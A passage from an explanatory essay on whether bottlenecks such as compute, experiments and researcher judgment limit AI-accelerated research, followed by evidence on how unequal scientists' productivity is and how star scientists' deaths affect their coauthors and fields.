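Trammell also wants to know how many more agents would be useful with better coordination tools. This matters more for the feedback loop than today's limit does, since the three cases differ in how fast the limit rises. His full paper, *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*, suggests using the history of the speedrun as evidence that is easier to get. If past improvements work just as well without one another, separate teams could have found them at the same time, but if many work only in combination with earlier ones, researchers probably had to find them in sequence.

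## The view that other inputs cap the gains from intelligence

Dario Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* argues that people should start asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much being smarter helps with a task when everything else stays the same. His example is an air force that has run out of planes, which gains little by hiring more pilots. Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, was imagining millions of AI copies, each smarter than a Nobel laureate. Limits on dividing up work restrict how many of those copies are useful, but his question applies even to one copy working alone.

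Amodei listed five things that could hold such researchers back. Cells and animals grow at their own speed. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too little data to choose between them. Some systems are too chaotic to predict, people and their laws restrict what researchers may do, and the laws of physics limit what is possible. He expects intelligent researchers to find ways around many of these limits over time, for example by inventing a laboratory method that replaces an experiment on live animals.

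In biology, he guesses that AI could make major discoveries at least ten times as fast, which would fit 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10. He is very skeptical of fitting a century into one year, because some experiments are slow and must be done in sequence. Part of his evidence for the tenfold speedup is the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system it comes from, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. Insight does seem to have been scarcer than equipment in this case. But a list of discoveries that people could have made earlier leaves out those that had to wait for better equipment, such as microscopes.

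### Research as a set of tasks

The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, built a model that gives Amodei's question a numerical answer. (Charles Jones, of the growth models, is a different economist.) The model treats research as a large set of tasks and combines them with a special kind of average:

research output = [average of (output of each task)^θ]^(1/θ)

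Here θ measures the strength of bottlenecks and is unrelated to the constant θ in the idea production function. At θ = 1, this is the ordinary average. At θ = −1, it is the harmonic mean, which depends mostly on the lowest values. Suppose two tasks each have an output of 1. If the output of one rises to a million, the ordinary average rises to about 500,000, but the harmonic mean rises only to just under 2.

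AI and other machines perform a share γ of the tasks, and people do the rest. M is how good the machines are at their tasks. A laboratory has a fixed budget and divides it between machines and people in whatever way produces the fastest progress. If C is how much more the machines get done per dollar than people would, which rises in proportion to M, then at θ = −1 the model gives

pace of progress = constant × [γ/√C + (1−γ)]^(−2)

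When C is 1, the bracket equals 1 whatever the value of γ, so giving more tasks to machines that are only as cost-effective as people gains nothing. As M goes to infinity, the first term disappears and the pace approaches a ceiling of 1/(1−γ)² times the pace at C = 1. This multiple is 4 when half of the tasks are automated and 100 when nine-tenths are.

In the first case, the ceiling is 4 rather than 2 because the laboratory can reallocate its budget. Perfect machines at half of the tasks would by themselves double the harmonic mean. They would also free the half of the budget that had paid for those tasks, which the laboratory could use to hire twice as many people for the remaining tasks.

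| Machines' output per dollar, relative to people's | Machines' share of spending (half of tasks automated) | Pace | Machines' share of spending (nine-tenths automated) | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1 | 90% | 1 |
| 4 | 33% | 1.8 | 82% | 3.3 |
| 100 | 9% | 3.3 | 47% | 28 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 3.9 | 8% | 84 |
| Unlimited | 0% | 4 | 0% | 100 |

In this model, a 1% rise in M speeds up progress by 1% multiplied by the machines' share of research spending. As the machines improve, their tasks require less money, so this share falls and each further improvement speeds up progress by less. With half of the tasks automated and machines 100 times as cost-effective as people, doubling M again would speed up progress by only about 6%.

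Benjamin Jones starts his own examples from a spending share of one-third, roughly the share of American research spending that goes to everything other than labor. At that share, unlimited machine intelligence makes progress at most 2.25 times as fast. This agrees with the table, where a one-third share corresponds to a pace of 1.78, and 4 divided by 1.78 is 2.25. If AI can do only half of the non-labor tasks, and the microscopes and buildings don't improve, the maximum speedup drops to 1.44 times.

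The ceiling is much higher if AI also takes over tasks that people do now. From the same starting point, an AI with unlimited intelligence could make progress 4 times as fast if it took over a quarter of the human tasks, and 225 times as fast if it took over 90% of them. Even an AI with unlimited intelligence would have to take over slightly more than half of the human tasks to make progress 10 times as fast.

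These numbers depend heavily on θ. The figure of −1 is the median from an earlier study by Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones, which estimated θ for hundreds of scientific and technical fields. That study covered how different people's contributions combine, so applying it to machines is a stretch. Jones adds that his computer takes a minute to invert a matrix that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics hasn't sped up by anything like that factor. This is good evidence about arithmetic but weaker evidence about an AI system that could also decide which question to study. Jones himself expects enormous gains in fields such as pure mathematics, where nearly all the tasks are thinking.

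A ceiling can also rise as AI improves. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) applies a similar model to AI research, with the same ceiling formula, but lets better AI take over more tasks. Progress can then keep accelerating even though people always do some of the work, if AI systems also become efficient enough to supply the labor. With estimates from recent AI progress, progress keeps accelerating in 49% of simulations, and efficiency is the tighter constraint in 80% of them. However, the model leaves out computing power for experiments, which would stay scarce even if AI could do every task a person does.

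### How low is the ceiling in AI research?

Davidson and Houlden's equation for research input corresponds to θ = 0, which puts no ceiling on the gains from more thinking. Researchers at Epoch AI objected that inputs in other industries are harder to substitute for one another. In American manufacturing, θ for labor and capital is about −0.4. They thought a value that low would end a software feedback loop before efficiency had improved tenfold.

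In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2025) works out what such values would mean for an AI company with a fixed stock of chips. The table extends his calculation to intermediate amounts of labor. It assumes that thinking and computing power are equally important at the start.

| Increase in cognitive labor | θ = 0 | θ = −0.2 | θ = −0.4 | θ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
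| 10 times | 3.2 times as fast | 2.8 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 times | 32 | 10 | 4.9 | 2.0 |
| 100,000 times | 316 | 20 | 5.5 | 2.0 |
| Unlimited | no ceiling | 32 | 5.7 | 2 |

At θ = −1, the ceiling is 2 rather than the 4 in Benjamin Jones's model because the company can't use the money it saves on labor to buy more chips.

Davidson thinks θ is probably between −0.2 and 0, and that the difference between those two values matters little until cognitive labor has grown about 100,000-fold. He seems to understate the difference. After a thousandfold increase, progress is already only a third as fast with θ = −0.2 as with θ = 0, and the effect on the feedback loop is even larger. With θ = −0.2, the same increase lowers the weight of thinking in research input from 50% to 20%, which would reduce Davidson and Houlden's r from 1.2 to about 0.5. The company would progress ten times as fast as before,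 but its pace would be falling unless something also made experiments cheaper.

He gives several reasons to distrust estimates from factories. They typically come from cases where the ratio of labor to capital changed by about a factor of two, whereas AI could multiply cognitive labor by thousands. Estimates over longer periods also tend to put θ closer to zero, perhaps because a factory needs time to reorganize for a new mix of workers and machines, but fast-thinking AI researchers might reorganize a laboratory in days or weeks.

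The factory studies also measure the effect of having more workers, not smarter or faster ones. The AI 2027 survey put the gain from replacing median researchers with top ones at a factor of about six. At θ = −0.4, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers could make progress only 5.7 times as fast. The two comparisons start from slightly different companies, but it is hard to believe that both numbers are right. Davidson finds any ceiling below a tenfold speedup implausible, based on conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with abundant labor. A skeptic could reply that researchers may overrate the benefits of better research.

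### Chips or experiments

Davidson also replies that the number of experiments can grow even if the supply of chips is fixed. Researchers need computing power to run experiments, and if AI software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Cognitive labor and the number of experiments would then both grow in proportion to A. Research input would therefore do the same, however poorly one substitutes for the other, and the loop would accelerate whenever λ is larger than β, as in the simplest version.

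This works only if small experiments remain informative. Suppose a useful experiment needs at least 1% as much computing power as the company's largest training run. As long as the company keeps using all its chips for that run, better software makes the largest model more capable but doesn't increase the number of useful experiments. The company could avoid this limit for a while by using the better software to train its largest models with less computing power, keeping their abilities steady.

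Some evidence suggests that large experiments matter. A University of Chicago team, writing for Epoch AI, reviewed past advances in algorithms and ran small tests of its own. It found that the largest advances took a lot of computing power to develop and validate, and that researchers couldn't simply have scaled them up from small versions.

On the other hand, Davidson points out that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of computing power for AI. The world can therefore run fewer near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago, yet software progress hasn't slowed. One reader replied that the number of experiments may not have fallen inside each company. A company that has gone from spending $1 million on a model to $100 million could still put half of its training budget into 500 experiments at a thousandth of the full size, because its whole budget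 has grown.

The same discussion included an objection to the version of this view in which the scarce input is computing power itself. Computing power for AI experiments had grown by about eight orders of magnitude in 13 years, and human labor by perhaps three or four. If the two were poor substitutes, labor should have become a severe bottleneck long ago. Davidson found this persuasive, but noted that the objection is weaker if the scarce input is near-frontier experiments, because their number has changed much less.

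### What AI companies bought

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to settle the question with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

Their method relies on how companies respond to prices. If computing power gets cheaper relative to researchers, a company that wants to keep its costs down will use more of it per researcher. The elasticity of substitution, σ, is the percentage by which computing power per researcher rises when its relative price falls by 1%. If σ is above 1, the two inputs are substitutes and research can keep speeding up as labor grows, but if σ is below 1, they are complements and the speedup has a ceiling. In terms of the earlier parameter θ, σ = 1/(1−θ), so σ = 1 corresponds to θ = 0.

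Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58 when they treated computing power as the input, and at −0.10 when they used the number of frontier-sized experiments instead. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments.

An invented example shows how the same purchases can support both conclusions. Suppose computing power becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, and a company responds by using 100 times as much per researcher. This strong response to the price change implies σ = 2. Now suppose the largest training runs also grew 100-fold. Each frontier-sized experiment is then ten times as expensive relative to wages, but the company runs as many per researcher as before. It hasn't replaced any experiments with labor, so σ is zero.

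If σ is above 1, the feedback loop accelerates when λ is larger than β. If σ is below 1, it accelerates only when β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as technology advances. In that case, even a fixed team of human researchers could produce an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. Chan and colleagues likewise say that the limited data rule out a software-driven explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to frontier training runs, but that nobody knows whether they must.

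The second estimate is less decisive than it looks. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research computing power, so they assumed that every company in every year used a third as much for research as for training. They took this ratio from a single report about OpenAI in 2024. The assumption makes the number of frontier-sized experiments constant, and they acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio has changed. The ratio differs between companies. According to Epoch AI, the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more computing power for experiments than for final training runs.

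The same shortcut weakens their main argument against the first estimate. They reason that if plain computing power were the right input, adding the size of training runs to the calculation shouldn't change σ. But they had calculated research computing power from training computing power, so adding the size of training runs could change σ even if plain computing power were the right input. The data also come from only four companies. Because the data treat all researchers as equally good, they can't show whether better researchers would need fewer experiments.

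### Experiments on experiments

Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, think better evidence will have to come from deliberate experiments. Even if θ is 0, meaning there is no ceiling, their estimates of r fall by a factor of three, from between 1.2 and 1.9 to between 0.4 and 0.6, when computing power makes up two-thirds of research input. Two-thirds is roughly computing power's share of OpenAI's research spending.

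One proposed experiment would give researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and measure how much each group improves an algorithm. Other proposed studies would test whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones, and estimate how much of past software progress came from better data rather than better algorithms. Few besides the leading companies could run the large-scale tests.

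The random budgets would have to cover a wide range. The formula predicts that a group whose computing power was cut to a tenth would work at 32% of its former pace if θ = 0 and at 28% if θ = −0.2. Few experiments could detect that difference, even though θ = −0.2 implies a 32-fold ceiling on the gains and θ = 0 implies none. Cutting the budget to a hundredth would widen the relative gap, with predicted paces of 10% and 6%.

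AI companies already have some of the relevant numbers. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how their research spending divides between people, data, computing power for experiments and computing power for running AI researchers. In Benjamin Jones's model, you can use the spending share to work out how much a small improvement in AI would help, but not how quickly that benefit would shrink.

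### Does judgment lift the ceiling?

Much of the disagreement is about where judgment belongs in the equation. In Benjamin Jones's model, choosing an experiment is a task like any other, so slower tasks still limit progress even when the choices are perfect. Judgment instead multiplies the value of every experiment in the AI Futures Model, so better judgment in effect raises the limit on progress.

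Better judgment can speed up research considerably before other inputs cap the gains. Suppose a company can run 100 experiments a month, and 10 of them teach its researchers something useful. With perfect judgment about which experiments to run, all 100 would be useful, and progress would be ten times as fast on the same chips. After that, the company could speed up only by learning more from each experiment, and a single training run may contain limited information about what to try next.

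Forethought interviewed researchers at AI companies, who suggested ways to get closer to that point, such as removing subtle bugs, stopping unpromising runs early and making every experiment as informative as today's best ones. Some expected only a small effect, while others thought it could be very large.

A variation on Ho and Whitfill's experiment could help decide between these views. A company could give strong and average teams the same two computing budgets, one ten times as large as the other. The strong teams should be ahead by the same factor on both budgets if judgment multiplies the value of each experiment, but their lead should shrink on the smaller one if judgment is another input whose gains are limited by computing power. With θ = −1, for example, a team with ten times the effective labor would be 1.8 times as fast as an average team on the large budget, but only 1.1 times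 as fast on the small one.

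## How unequal researchers are in output and ability

Forecasters disagree about how much better the best researchers are than ordinary ones. In the AI Futures Model, the top researcher's taste is 3.7 times the median, and Kokotajlo has suggested a much larger gap. Even a modest change in the top-to-median ratio could determine whether progress accelerates. Better taste alone would accelerate progress once the ratio exceeds about 5.3, assuming that m rises with the logarithm of the ratio, as in the earlier comparison of forecasters, and that Lifland's other December 2025 figures stay the same.

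Scientists differ by far more than that in publications, citations and pay. But a scientist can also publish more because of luck, a bigger laboratory or a famous name, and an AI system with the same abilities wouldn't inherit any of these.

### Half of the papers from a tenth of the authors

Researchers differ much more in output than men do in height. The tallest man in a thousand is only about an eighth taller than the median man. The table lists how many papers each member of two invented laboratories wrote.

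| | Papers by each of ten researchers | Total | Median | Top researcher's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory A | 8, 9, 9, 10, 10, 10, 10, 11, 11, 12 | 100 | 10 | 12% |
| Laboratory B | 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 6, 10, 18, 53 | 100 | 3.5 | 53% |

Both laboratories average ten papers per person, but seven of the ten people in laboratory B are below that average. Statisticians call a distribution like B's heavy-tailed, because extreme values are common enough to make up a large part of the total. If each laboratory lost its most productive person, output would fall by an eighth in A and by more than half in B.

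Real publication counts resemble laboratory B. Alfred Lotka (1926), in *The Frequency Distribution of Scientific Productivity*, counted the entries for each chemist whose name began with A or B in a ten-year index of chemistry publications. Of the 6,891 chemists, 58% had one entry and 15% had two. His figures imply that the 11% with seven or more entries had 54% of the entries. *Success in Science* (2026) gives nearly the same proportions for modern Europe, where 10% of scientists produce 50% of the publications.

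Lotka summarized the pattern as an inverse square law, in which the number of people with n papers is 1/n² times the number with one. Since each has n papers, the group's total output is 1/n times that of the one-paper authors. This fraction shrinks so slowly as n grows that authors with 100 to 1,000 papers would write about as many in total as authors with 10 to 100.

Lotka's law is less reliable for the most prolific researchers, where it matters most. Bensman and Smolinsky (2016), in *Lotka's Inverse Square Law of Scientific Productivity*, point out that Lotka fitted his line only to chemists with up to 30 entries, leaving out the most prolific ones, who had 17% of the entries. *Causal asymmetry suggests productivity underlies scientific collaboration* (2026) finds that publication counts in newer data closely follow a lognormal distribution, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell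 curve. This distribution is also heavy-tailed, but it allows for fewer extreme cases than Lotka's law does.

The most prolific chemist in Lotka's index, Emil Abderhalden, had 346 entries in ten years. Lotka warned that nobody had produced these entries unassisted, because he had credited every joint paper to its senior author. A very high count therefore partly reflected how much help a researcher had.

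### Multiplied skills and compounding advantages

William Shockley explained the lognormal pattern in *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories* (1957). He argued that publishing a paper takes several abilities whose effects multiply. A scientist has to think of a good problem, work on it effectively, recognize a worthwhile result, decide when to stop, write well, learn from criticism, submit the paper and persist through revisions. Someone 10% better at all eight would be about 2.1 times as productive (1.1^8), and someone 50% better would be about 26 times as productive.

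The result is lognormal because multiplying numbers adds their logarithms, and the sum of many independent quantities tends to follow a bell curve. People who differ only modestly in each skill can therefore differ enormously in output. Some of that difference wouldn't be useful to an AI company, because persistence in submitting and revising papers doesn't improve an algorithm. Without submission and revision, a scientist who is 50% better at every remaining skill is 11 times as productive, instead of 26.

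However, a lognormal distribution can also arise among people of equal ability. Suppose a good year brings grants and students, which raise the next year's output by some percentage. Over twenty years, these gains multiply together, just as Shockley's skills do. Sociologists call this cumulative advantage.

There is good evidence for cumulative advantage. *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) cites a study of grant applicants just above and just below the cutoff for funding. Those who narrowly won received more than twice as much further funding as those who narrowly lost, although the two groups were presumably about equally able. But cumulative advantage can't explain why scientists already differ at the start of their careers, as *Top performers and top journals* (2026) points out. Some seem outstanding from the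 beginning, which sociologists attribute to a "sacred spark".

If a star researcher's output comes from ability, a company that builds an AI system with the same ability can run it on every chip it owns. But copying that ability would achieve a lot less if much of the output comes from grants and students accumulated over twenty years.

### Luck and a stable personal factor

Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, tried to separate luck from the qualities that stay constant throughout a scientist's career. They studied 2,887 physicists who had been publishing for at least 20 years, and measured each paper's impact by its citations after ten years. A physicist's most cited paper was equally likely to come at any point in the sequence of their papers. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for his first paper, while John Fenn won one for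 work he published after Yale forced him to retire.

One might conclude that every paper is a ticket in the same lottery and that famous scientists just buy more tickets. Sinatra and colleagues tested this and rejected it, because the papers with the highest impact came from physicists whose other papers also did well. They proposed instead that

impact of a paper = Q × p

where p is luck, which has the same distribution for everyone, and Q is a fixed number for each scientist. On a logarithmic scale, the variance of luck was 0.93 and the variance of Q was 0.21. Q therefore explains only about 18% of the variation in impact between papers.

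If Q is lognormally distributed with that variance, the top physicist in a thousand has a Q about 4.1 times the median. This is close to the AI Futures Model's 3.7, which comes from a survey of guesses. Physicists also differ in how many papers they write, and those with a high Q write slightly more. When Q and the number of papers are both counted, the top physicist in a thousand can expect about 14 times the median physicist's total citations.

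The same equation shows why people disagree about whether many ordinary researchers can match an exceptional one. A physicist with a Q of 10 who writes 100 papers can expect the best one to get about 250 citations. A physicist with a Q of 1.2 who writes as many can expect about 30. Measured by total citations, the stronger physicist matches about eight of the weaker ones. But for their best paper to reach 250 citations, the weaker physicists would have to write roughly 450,000 papers, or 100 each from about 4,500 people. That calculation assumes luck remains lognormal in extremely rare cases. So how many ordinary researchers it takes to match a better one depends on whether progress comes from many small improvements or a few large ones.

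Sinatra and colleagues acknowledge that Q could reflect a scientist's education or employer rather than ability, and the equation would be the same either way. Their main sample leaves out people who quit academia early, which probably makes physicists look more alike than they are.

Ibrahim and Zaki applied the idea to programmers who publish open-source software packages, and measured each work's impact by how many other packages came to depend on it. They compared works close together in a career with works far apart. A permanent personal factor should make even distant works similarly successful, whereas momentum from one success should fade. The permanent factor explained about a fifth of the persistence in impact, and momentum the rest. Ibrahim and Zaki don't call the permanent factor ability, because other programmers judge code partly by who wrote it.

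Short-lived momentum is a less likely explanation for Q in physics. Sinatra and colleagues compared the first and second halves of long careers and found that, for 95% of the physicists, Q changed no more than it would by chance. This doesn't rule out a lasting advantage, such as a job at a prestigious university.

### What professors would pay to do more research

In *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science*, Bertolotti, Myers and Tham (2025) estimated professors' productivity from how much salary they would give up to get a grant, rather than from their output. They reasoned that a professor who can do more with a grant should be willing to give up more salary for it.

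They used a survey sent to about 132,000 professors at major American research institutions. Only 3.3% completed it, which left 4,003 after exclusions, although respondents and nonrespondents had similar publication and grant records. Respondents considered up to four imaginary offers from their employers, each lasting five years:

- an extra $250,000 of guaranteed research funding, for a lower salary
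- an extra $1 million of guaranteed research funding, for a lower salary
- no administrative duties, for a lower salary
- 20 more hours of duties a month, for a higher salary

For each offer, professors gave the lowest salary they would accept. The median professor would give up about 10 cents of salary for a dollar of research funding, and $68 to avoid an hour of administration.

Bertolotti and colleagues then fitted the answers to a model in which

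research output = a × funding^g × time^(1−g)

Here *g* is how much a professor's work depends on money rather than time, and it tends to be high in chemistry and low in economics. Productivity, *a*, is how much a professor gets out of a given amount of funding and time. Professors in the model can also value salary, leisure and research differently, so one who would pay more for a grant isn't necessarily more productive.

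Within broad fields such as the natural sciences, professors at the 90th percentile of productivity were about 52 times as productive as those at the 10th. Comparing people in narrower fields and adjusting for other differences reduced the ratio to 29. By comparison, manufacturing firms in the same industry typically differ in productivity by a factor of 1.5 to 5. Productivity accounted for 46% of the variance in professors' output, and the rest came from differences in funding, time and how much their work depended on each.

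Among the top fifth of professors, productivity roughly followed a power law with an exponent of 2 to 3, so a professor whose productivity is ten times as rare is 2.2 to 3.2 times as productive. Going from the top tenth to the top thousandth would then multiply productivity by 5 to 10. Kokotajlo's guess of ten is at the upper end of this range, while the AI Futures Model's curve gives 2.2 for the same step.

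The table puts these estimates on the same scale by assuming that each follows a lognormal distribution.

| Estimate | 90th percentile relative to 10th | Top one in a thousand relative to median |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste in the AI Futures Model | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| Impact per paper (Q), Sinatra and colleagues | 3.2 | 4.1 |
| Expected impact over a career, Sinatra and colleagues | 8.8 | 14 |
| Productivity in narrow fields, Bertolotti and colleagues | 29 | 58 |
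| Productivity in broad fields, Bertolotti and colleagues | 52 | about 120 |

Bertolotti and colleagues reasonably call their estimates plausible upper bounds, because the survey measures what professors believe about their own productivity, and overconfident people look more productive than they are. Those beliefs correlate with actual publications and citations, and citations in the sample are about as unequal as the estimated productivity, with a ratio of 56. This only partly confirms the estimates, because well-funded professors also get more citations.

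Bertolotti and colleagues also warn that any resource the survey didn't measure will inflate the productivity estimates. For example, a professor with unusually good students would seem to get more out of each dollar. The estimates also can't separate ability from accumulated advantage, so a professor whose reputation attracts collaborators and readers would look more able.

If ability accounted for only half of the variance on a logarithmic scale, the ratio of 29 within narrow fields would fall to 11, and the top-to-median ratio would fall from 58 to about 18. The top-to-median ratio would fall to 3.7 only if ability accounted for just a tenth of the variance. These figures are weaker evidence for larger differences in taste than they may seem, because productivity in this sense also includes working quickly, writing well and managing people. AI companies also hire selectively, so their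 staff probably differ less from one another than professors across the country do.

### When a small advantage earns a hundred times the pay

Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) estimates that the most sought-after AI researchers earn over $30 million a year, compared with about $1 million for most of their colleagues and $50,000 for a postdoctoral researcher. It argues that large gaps in pay would exist even if the best researchers were only slightly better, so these salaries alone don't show that the gaps in ability are large.

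In *The Economics of Superstars* (1981), the economist Sherwin Rosen described how small differences in ability can lead to much larger differences in reward. This requires that one person's work can reach a large market and that greater quantity can't easily make up for lower quality. For example, Usain Bolt won the 100 meters at the 2012 Olympics by 0.12 seconds, a margin of little more than 1%, but got far more attention than the runner-up. Billions of people could watch him, and no number of slightly slower sprinters could take his place. A plumber can fix only one sink at a time, so being slightly better than other plumbers is worth much less.

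Epoch AI thinks AI research meets both conditions. Almost a billion people use ChatGPT, which runs on a handful of models, so one researcher's improvement can reach every user. Chips limit how many experiments a lab can run, so hiring more researchers can't easily make up for worse choices about what to test.

Its example is a company that can run ten large experiments at a time. A superstar learns something useful from three of them and a very good researcher from two. Additional very good researchers don't help much, because they get the same two insights. The table assigns each insight an invented value of $100 million.

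| Researchers | Useful experiments out of ten | Value of the insights |
|---|---|---|
| One very good researcher | 2 | $200 million |
| 100 very good researchers | 2 | $200 million |
| One superstar | 3 | $300 million |

Suppose that very good researchers are plentiful and cost $1 million each. The superstar is worth $100 million more to the company than any of them, so competing companies could bid the superstar's pay up to about $101 million. The superstar would then earn about 100 times as much for being 1.5 times as good. If the company replaced its very good researchers with AI copies of the superstar, it would get only 1.5 times as many insights from the same chips.

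The example depends on very good researchers all missing the same third insight. If a second very good researcher would have spotted it, the company could hire both for $2 million and the superstar's premium would disappear. A large premium therefore suggests that companies don't think they can replace their best researchers with a larger number of less able ones, though it doesn't show how much better the best are. This somewhat supports the view that judgment matters more than headcount.

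But companies have other reasons to pay so much. Epoch AI notes that top researchers know the results of expensive experiments that competitors haven't run, and that many also manage teams. Companies that believe they are in a race for a huge prize may also pay a great deal for a slightly better chance of winning.

### Output, pay and equal resources

Suppose that Ana would make progress twice as fast as Ben if they had the same staff and chips. Their company notices and gives her four times as much of both as Ben gets. If progress rises with the square root of these resources, Ana now makes progress four times as fast as Ben. Rival companies try to hire her, and her pay rises to 50 times his. Ana is 2, 4 or 50 times as good as Ben, depending on whether we compare their output with equal resources, their actual output or their pay.

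The figure of 2 is the right one for models of AI research. These models already have separate terms for the number of researchers and the computing power for experiments, so using the figure of 4 would count Ana's extra resources twice. Using the figure of 50 would treat competition for her services as part of her ability. The AI Futures Model requires a still narrower comparison, which leaves out coding skill.

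None of the estimates measures exactly this. Bertolotti and colleagues come closest in principle, because they compare professors with equal funding and time, but their ratios probably reflect a lot besides ability. A single lucky success has less effect on Sinatra and colleagues' Q, but Q doesn't adjust for how much money or help went into each paper. Both estimates are compatible with a top-to-median ratio between 4 and 20, so a taste-only acceleration is possible but not certain.

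Even a perfect measure of what researchers produce with equal resources could exaggerate how much they add to their field. If Ana makes a discovery in March that Ben would have made in June, she has only brought it forward by three months. One can study this more directly by looking at how other researchers manage after a star scientist dies.

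## What happens when star scientists die or leave

Scientists who work with a star publish more than those who don't, but the star may not be the reason, because stars can choose their collaborators and good scientists seek them out. In *Superstar Extinction*, a study of eminent American life scientists, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) found that 28% of the coauthors were eminent themselves, compared with about 5% of all life scientists by the same standard. Shared surroundings cause a similar problem. Waldinger (2010) points out that a better laboratory makes professors more productive and also helps their doctoral students. The students of productive professors would then do well even if the professors taught them nothing.

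A sudden death avoids much of this because it ends a collaboration for reasons unrelated to how the work was going. Economists compare the dead star's coauthors with similar scientists whose own star is still alive. Suppose the coauthors go from 20 papers a year before the death to 18 afterward, while the comparison group goes from 20 to 21 over the same years. Without the death, the coauthors would presumably have reached 21 too, so the death reduced their output by 3 papers a year, or about 14%. The comparison is fair only if both groups' output was following the same trend before the death, which researchers can check in earlier data.

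### What coauthors lose

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang identified 10,349 life scientists who stood out for their funding, citations, patents or prizes. They studied the 112 who had died suddenly between 1979 and 2003, at 67 or younger, while still active in research. These stars had 5,267 coauthors on the faculties of American medical schools, or about 47 each. The study matched nearly every coauthor with a scientist who had worked with a living star and had a similar career, publication record and history of collaboration.

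After the death, the coauthors' output fell by about 8% relative to their matches. This measure gives more weight to papers in frequently cited journals. The drop was about 5% when papers written with the star were left out. The decline took three or four years to become clear and showed no sign of recovery. As a check, the economists assigned invented dates of death to the matched scientists' living stars, and found no effect.

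The decline started slowly, which makes grief an unlikely explanation, since grief would presumably do the most harm in the first year. The disruption of active teams doesn't explain much either, because the average coauthor had written fewer than three papers with the star, the last of them nine years before the death. Coauthors at the star's own institution lost about as much output as those elsewhere.

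Coauthors lost no more when the star had sat on a government funding panel or had raised unusually large grants, so less help with funding doesn't seem to explain the losses. But the quarter of coauthors whose topics overlapped most with the star's lost roughly a further 11%. Coauthors of the most heavily cited stars also seemed to lose more, though the evidence for that is weaker. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the coauthors had lost a source of ideas, but admit that they couldn't test every kind of influence, such as a star speaking privately to a journal editor on a coauthor's behalf.

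The star's 47 coauthors each lose only 5% of their output, but together they lose the output of about two and a half coauthors, on top of whatever the star would have written. By the time of the death, the average star had published 140 papers and the average coauthor 88, so the star's own output equaled that of perhaps 1.6 coauthors. This rough estimate suggests that stars add more to science through their coauthors than through their own papers, but it leaves out everyone who never worked with the star.

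### Outsiders move in

*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examines whole fields instead of coauthors. The title comes from physicist Max Planck's remark that new scientific truths win because their opponents eventually die.

They studied 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003. For each paper that a star's laboratory published in the five years before the star died, they collected the other papers on the same topic and treated them as a small field. One field consists of 72 papers related to a 1998 study of how yeast forms spores, by the laboratory of the biologist Ira Herskowitz, who died in 2003. They compared the 3,076 fields built this way with 31,142 fields built around papers from the same journals and years, by stars of similar age who were still alive.

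After a star's death, the star's collaborators published about 21% fewer papers in the field, while everyone else published about 9% more. Collaborators had written only about a ninth of the field's papers, so the total number of papers rose by about 5%, although that estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. These figures exclude the star's own papers. The drop among collaborators and the rise among everyone else both kept growing in the following years, and the results held for both sudden and expected deaths.

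The 21% is much larger than the 8% that coauthors lost in the earlier study. One reason may be that the 8% covers everything the coauthors published, while the 21% covers only their papers in the star's field. Some coauthors probably moved to other topics.

Judging by citations, the additional papers were unusually good. Scientists who had never worked with the star published 38% more papers that ended up in the top 1% by citations, while the number in the bottom quarter hardly changed. Most of the growth came from people who had published little or nothing in the field before. They worked on its central questions with newer ideas, and mostly cited work from outside the field.

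It's not obvious why these outsiders didn't come earlier. Only three of the 452 stars had recently served on the panels that award grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, and only three had edited a journal. Azoulay and colleagues think that outsiders simply didn't want to take on a dominant figure. Consistent with this, papers by non-collaborators rose by 13% after the deaths of stars with above-median citations, and by a statistically insignificant 4% after the deaths of the other stars. Non-collaborators didn't publish more in fields where a highly cited star's surviving collaborators sat on NIH panels, but there were few such fields.

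So a star may hold a field back. In an earlier version of the study, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2015) concluded that stars tend to keep their position "a bit too long". The published version is rightly more cautious. The outsiders didn't publish more in total; they wrote more papers in the dead star's field and correspondingly fewer in others. The fields that grew most had also been losing momentum just before the death, so a star's effect on a field in those last years may not represent the effect over the whole career.

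Most of the growth came from the fields of stars who died relatively young, while the effect was small and uncertain for those who died at an advanced age. This doesn't fit well with the idea of old scientists clinging to power.

### Helpful stars and ordinary partners

Losing some productive scientists hurts coauthors more than losing others. Oettl (2012), in *Reconceptualizing Stars*, compared the coauthors of 149 immunologists who died between 1978 and 2008 with the coauthors of 149 living immunologists with similar records. He measured the immunologists' helpfulness by counting how often other people thanked them in *The Journal of Immunology*. An immunologist counted as helpful after reaching the top 20% for thanks in any year, and as productive after reaching the top 5% for both citations and weighted publications.

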